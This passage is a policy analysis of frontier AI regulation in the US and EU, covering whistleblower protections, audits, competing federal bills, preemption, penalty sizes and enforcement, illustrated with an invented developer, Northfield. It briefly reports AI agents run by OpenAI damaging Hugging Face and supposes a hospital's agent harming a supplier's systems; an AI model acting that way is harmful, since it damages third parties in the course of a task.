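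These protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A contractor who labels data, or a salesperson who overhears something alarming, must rely on more general laws. New York's AI law has no whistleblower rules, but the state's labour law protects both employees and contractors. The EU's whistleblower directive also covers contractors and has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

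Congress could close the gap nationwide. The draft Great American AI Act would have protected AI whistleblowers, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Its sponsors turned the core of that draft into the FRONTIER Act in July, but their summary of the new bill lists no such protection.

### Annual audits in Illinois

Starting in 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. Such an audit mostly compares what a company did with what it promised, so the auditor has little to check if the promise is vague. If Northfield AI, the invented developer, promises that two people will approve every transfer of weights, the auditor can pick some transfers, ask to see both approvals and interview the people who gave them.

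Annual audits are also slow for this industry. If Northfield releases a model every four months, an audit of 2028 published in March 2029 would mostly cover models the company had already replaced. The audit could still catch bad habits that carry over from one model to the next, such as approvers who don't read what they approve.

The auditor's independence may matter more than the timing. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) compares private testers to the credit rating agencies that, before the financial crisis, were paid by the banks selling shaky mortgage securities and gave those securities top grades. Lorica would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, which has tested how products fail for more than a century. A simpler safeguard would be to have the regulator choose the auditor and bill the developer. New York already charges large developers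 for its own oversight, so this wouldn't be a big step.

### Three federal designs

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July 2026. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it had three tiers, each adding to the duties of the one below:

- Any developer of a model above 10^26 FLOP would publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents.
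- A large developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also register, follow a published framework and pay for an annual compliance audit.
- A very large developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending, would also hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department.

Unlike the auditor, the verifier would judge whether the company's precautions were good enough, not only whether staff had followed them. It could see unredacted records at any time. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

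The Secretary could then suspend the model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and each order would have to state its reasons and the conditions for ending it. No federal official could restrict a model on these grounds in any other way. These terms would have addressed most of the complaints about the order against Anthropic's Fable in June. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that Anthropic's own draft is much weaker than this bill.

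"Good enough" meant that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that companies with a strong incentive to release their models would make that calculation themselves. The two newer proposals, which appeared at the start of December, would give the government more of the decision. Hashim and colleagues compare them with Trahan's revised bill:

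| | FRONTIER, original | FRONTIER, revised | MONITOR | SAFE AI draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the model or developer | Licensed private verifiers | Private verifiers | Private verifiers | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Release | Developer decides; the Secretary can suspend | No binding federal safety standards; government can block dangerous models | Needs approval first | Model must meet federal standards; the Secretary can block it |
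| Stronger state laws | Displaced on the same subjects | Survive | Survive | Survive |

The SAFE AI draft would have evaluators test models before internal use as well as before release. It would also let the government limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues call it the strongest of the three but criticise its timetable. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. At the growth rate Epoch AI forecast, the largest training runs would be about ten times bigger by then.

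All three bills need a regulator that can do the work. Under the FRONTIER Act, the public would be using a model before a slow office had finished reviewing it. Under MONITOR, a slow office would either delay the model's release or approve it without a proper review. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly says that a release requirement run by CAISI, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would bind only "in proportion to CAISI’s capacity". It adds that with roughly five frontier companies, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors.

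Twenty evaluators at each of five companies would cost $50 million a year if each evaluator cost $500,000, including computing and support. The June draft would have given CAISI twice that, $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Hiring evaluators may be harder than paying for them. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes CAISI as sidelined and short of talent after the departures of Chris Fall and Paul Christiano. It also points out that the original bill gave nearly all its duties to a new under secretary and didn't mention CAISI. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, Americans for Responsible Innovation suggests that a government could start with its own testers and later hand routine work to private assessors, provided that it approves the assessors and can still act when they fail.

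The SAFE AI draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A victim such as Hugging Face could presumably sue for its losses, even if few officials had been watching. That case would be fairly simple because OpenAI was running the agents itself. If a hospital's badly configured agent damaged a supplier's computers, the court would have to decide how much of the damage to attribute to the model and how much to the hospital, which Lorica thinks will be difficult.

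### One national rule or a federal floor

In November 2025 President Trump called for "one Federal Standard" in place of fifty state regimes, and an executive order the next month created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't displace a state law by itself, so full pre-emption needs an act of Congress. Jung (2026) argues in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that passing one will take bipartisan compromise.

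The theft of Cedar's weights shows why developers want one rule. Once somebody had died, Northfield owed California and New York the same four facts by different deadlines. Other states could add their own rules. A White House official told Spangler that "the most restrictive States should not dictate national AI policy". The original FRONTIER Act's sponsors made the milder argument that developers need a single clear standard, and their bill left states free to regulate how people use AI.

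That bill was stricter than the state laws in some respects. It counted any theft of weights as a critical safety incident, even if no one was hurt, and it set daily penalties. Its opponents were more worried about future state laws, because the bill permanently barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Its effect on existing laws was also unclear. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* describes it as overriding new state laws, but the sponsors' summary names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets.

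A federal floor would set minimum duties and let states go further. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling", and the Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, wants to leave room for Utah to set its own safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues add that California's experience can give Congress evidence about what works. It has already provided such evidence. Within a year of SB 53's signing, the Hugging Face attack revealed a gap in the law's definition of an incident, and California began planning a fix. If federal law had permanently barred states from going further, California would have had to wait for Congress.

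That seems a stronger argument than the inconvenience of several forms, at least while only three states have such laws. But a federal floor needs a rule for deciding which law is stricter. The revised FRONTIER Act would keep more protective state laws and displace weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast. Suppose a state requires reports within 72 hours but only when someone is hurt, and the federal law allows 15 days but covers every escape. Each protects people better in some cases. Congress could avoid years of litigation by comparing the laws duty by duty and accepting one shared form for all.

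The Senate may still choose a federal standard that states cannot exceed. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill in September that would override state laws, require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and let the government block unsafe models. Companies could challenge such a block in federal court.

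### Penalties as incentives

A fine deters a company only if it costs more than the company gains by breaking the rule. The table shows the largest penalty for a single violation, or for 30 days of one where the fine grows daily:

| Penalty | Amount | Share of $500 million in revenue | Share of $30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, any violation; New York, first violation | $1 million | 0.2% | 0.003% |
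| New York, each later violation | $3 million | 0.6% | 0.01% |
| FRONTIER Act (original), ordinary breach | $30 million | 6% | 0.1% |
| FRONTIER Act (original), breach of an emergency order | $300 million | 60% | 1% |
| AI Kill Switch Act, ordinary breach | $60 million | 12% | 0.2% |
| AI Kill Switch Act, breach of an emergency order | $600 million | 120% | 2% |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, if higher | 3% or slightly more | 3% |

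The state penalties are too small to change a commercial decision. A company with $500 million in annual revenue earns $9.6 million a week. If it skips a promised safety test to release a model a week early, and the model adds 11% to its sales, the extra sales that week exceed a first fine in New York. Bad publicity and lawsuits probably worry the company more.

How a court counts violations could matter more than the maximum penalty. A developer that hid 50 reportable incidents would owe New York up to $1 million if the court counted them as one violation, but up to $148 million if it counted each separately. The statute should specify whether each hidden incident is a separate violation.

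The AI Kill Switch Act's fine of $20 million a day, or $600 million a month, would ruin a company near the bill's revenue threshold but may be too low for the largest companies. If Cedar earned $30 billion a year, a complete shutdown would cost Northfield about $82 million a day in revenue, four times the fine for refusing. Leaving aside running costs, the fine is smaller than the lost revenue for any model that earns more than $7.3 billion a year. The original FRONTIER Act's daily fine was half as large, but it also made wilful violations a crime, which executives can't treat as a business expense. A percentage fine like the EU's adjusts to the size of the company without amending the law.

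### Enforcement so far

There appear to be no public fines under SB 53 or the EU's rules for general-purpose models. California's suit against OpenAI is the most important case to date, but it concerns an attack that SB 53 apparently didn't cover, so it may provide little evidence of how well that law works. New York can't enforce its law until January.

The EU has had trouble getting incident reports. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI didn't report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, which distributes code to programmers. OpenAI also hasn't said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty about which incidents count may be part of the reason. The Commission could clear that up with guidance, which would cost less than a lawsuit and help every developer.

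### Does the whole set favour big companies?

Many compliance costs are fixed, so they burden small companies more. Reporting alone costs little. The Commerce Department estimated in 2024 that its proposed quarterly reports would take covered companies a total of about 5,000 hours a year. At the $157 an hour the department allowed for lawyers in its cloud proposal, that comes to $785,000, or about $52,000 each for 15 companies.

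Security and audits would cost much more. If Northfield needed 20 more staff at $400,000 each and a $5 million audit, it would spend $13 million a year. That is 2.6% of revenue for a company earning $500 million, but only 0.04% for one earning $30 billion. A large company might welcome such a rule if it kept smaller rivals out.

Supporters can reply that tiers remove most of the problem. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the original FRONTIER Act, said the bill would cover only a handful of companies and spare start-ups. A company that can pay $139 million for a training run can also afford to file an incident report. But tiers don't help a company that has just crossed a threshold, so heavier duties should begin a year or so after it does.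 The duty to protect model weights should apply immediately.

### Work that moves abroad, and developers already there

Critics also warn that strict rules will push research to other countries or help China catch up. New York's law and the EU's both apply to models that people use in those places, so a developer couldn't escape them by moving its laboratory. Few companies would give up the American market to save $13 million a year.

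Requiring approval before release could set developers back much more. A 30-day wait would use up about 15% of the six- to seven-month lead in cyber capability that the best closed models have over Chinese open-weight ones. The developer's own research could continue during the wait unless the law also covered internal use. Supporters of approval should therefore accept a firm deadline for decisions and the need for enough staff to meet it.

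The objection that the duties miss foreign and open-weight developers is harder to answer. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, argues that governments can regulate how people use AI within their borders, but that structural constraints weaken their control over its development worldwide. A New York court can fine a Chinese developer, but it can't easily collect from a company with no US assets. The EU makes most foreign providers appoint a representative in Europe, which gives officials a local contact. Neither fines nor a local representative can recall model weights once they are public.

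Supporters can still argue that dangerous abilities have usually appeared first in closed American models, so the duties at least give defenders some time to prepare. That is a good reason to have the duties, but not to treat them as a lasting answer to open-weight models.

### Paperwork

A final objection is that the duties might produce a lot of paperwork without improving safety much. Developers write their own frameworks, many of them vague, and the California and New York offices that receive the reports have few staff. The objection is fair for much of what the two states require.

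Ziosi and colleagues value the reports because they give legislators evidence for the next law. But the evidence is useful only if somebody checks the reports, and a small office can't check everything. Every three months, it could pick one promise from each developer's framework, without warning, and ask for the records that show the developer kept it. With five developers, that would be 20 checks a year, which two or three capable people could do well.
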